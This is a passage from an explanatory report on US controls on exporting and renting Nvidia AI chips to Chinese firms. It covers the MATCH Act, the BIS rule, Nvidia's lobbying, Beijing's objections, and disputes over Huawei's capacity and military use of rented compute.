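Huang argues that cutting off rented Nvidia chips creates demand for Chinese ones, such as Huawei's. The MATCH Act would make it harder for Chinese factories to meet that demand. It would restrict machines from ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing equipment, and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened the bill to allow this with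 American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, so the Dutch government may be slow to cooperate.

Warren supports all three measures set to go into the defence bill. According to Faisal, she summed them up as no chips for China, no equipment to make them, and a tag on every exported chip "so we can tell what country it goes to". Her summary omits renting, the one practice that knowing a chip's country doesn't help to stop.

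In 2025, with White House backing, Nvidia successfully lobbied to have a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill. At the hearing, Banks said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment. The Information, which 황 cites, had interpreted the coming BIS rule as a possible sign that Nvidia was losing influence in Washington. Scott's endorsement three weeks later fits that interpretation.

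Open opposition had become rare, but some remained. On 17 November, a day after BIS announced its rule, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, called for a defence bill without the chip controls, to avoid harming the American AI chip industry (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

### Beijing's position

A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry responded to the BIS rule on 17 November, expressing "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition". The spokesperson said the move departed from a consensus between the Chinese and US presidents and disrupted the global semiconductor supply chain, Tao and Chi report. Beijing had already denounced the plan to put three export control measures in the defence bill as a threat to supply chains, Chow reported in July 2026 in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

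These objections are hard to reconcile with Beijing's own policy. The Chinese government has discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's chips at home and held up deliveries of the H200, yet it protests when Washington restricts their use of similar chips abroad. It may want its companies to train on the best chips while Huawei gets the domestic market, and renting in Malaysia allowed both. Or it may object to any extension of American law to third countries, whatever the effect on its own firms. Either way, the American rule makes Xiang's advice to keep developing Chinese chips easier to justify in Beijing.

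### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how much losing rented chips would slow Chinese developers. Huang has long argued that restrictions hurt American competitiveness without slowing Chinese AI. Tencent has warned about its next model, and Moonshot has warned that its releases could come half as often, which suggest that losing access would slow them. Both companies want the rule relaxed and may be exaggerating. Their release dates after 17 February, when existing providers will need licences, will be better evidence than anything said so far, although Beijing's import limits or ordinary technical problems could also cause delays.

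The sides also disagree about how quickly Huawei can grow. If its output stays at a few percent of Nvidia's until 2028, as Epoch AI thinks possible, cutting off rentals would deprive Chinese developers of several years of compute, and few of Nvidia's lost customers could find another supplier. If Huawei improves much faster, Washington will have given up both the revenue and the ability to close the rental accounts later. Huang and Amodei could agree on Huawei's likely production and still disagree about the cutoff, because Huang worries about who will supply the world's AI hardware in ten years and Amodei worries about how soon China will have powerful models.

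There is less evidence on how often rented compute serves the Chinese military. In August 2024 Reuters published a review of Chinese tender documents that found at least eleven state-linked entities seeking restricted American technology or cloud services. But seeking access doesn't prove that an entity got it, and a state-linked university may not be doing military work. Supporters of restriction don't think they need to show that the military has used rented compute, because Beijing could order a civilian company to hand over a model at any time. Nvidia replies that the military would not rely on American technology, but this is a guess. Both claims are hard to test from outside China, and customer checks in Malaysia would not settle the matter, because the handover would happen after the model had left the data center.
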